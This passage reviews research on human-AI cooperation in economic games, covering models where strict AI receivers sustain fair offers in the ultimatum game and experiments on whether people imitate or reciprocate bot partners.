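Under strong selection, more than 80 AI receivers would still lead human proposers to make fair offers, because low offers would earn less. But human receivers' thresholds would drift and, in the long run, be high only about half the time. People would then make fair offers mainly because AI agents enforced them, and these offers could disappear if an operator removed the agents.

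Experiments give mixed evidence on copying. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people tended to behave more selfishly towards these players and try to exploit them. However, *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that people still followed the crowd when they knew the others were bots.

People also respond to how a program treats them. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants' odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a partner who returned cooperation as with one who chose at random, and about 44% lower with one who never cooperated. This supports the idea that strict AI agents can influence people. It doesn't support the model's copying rule, because participants were reciprocating rather than imitating successful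 agents.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people cooperate differently when they think a partner is an AI. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public-goods game, and the researchers told some groups that the bot was human. People's contributions depended on how the group behaved, not on what they were told about the bot. But participants saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not single out the bot to exploit or ignore it.

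Models of fairness often disagree with experiments, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the models assume that people copy successful neighbours. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter could separate the two effects of strict AI receivers by showing some human receivers the AI agents' thresholds and earnings, and showing others only those of other people. If high thresholds spread equally in both groups, copying AI agents would not explain the spread.
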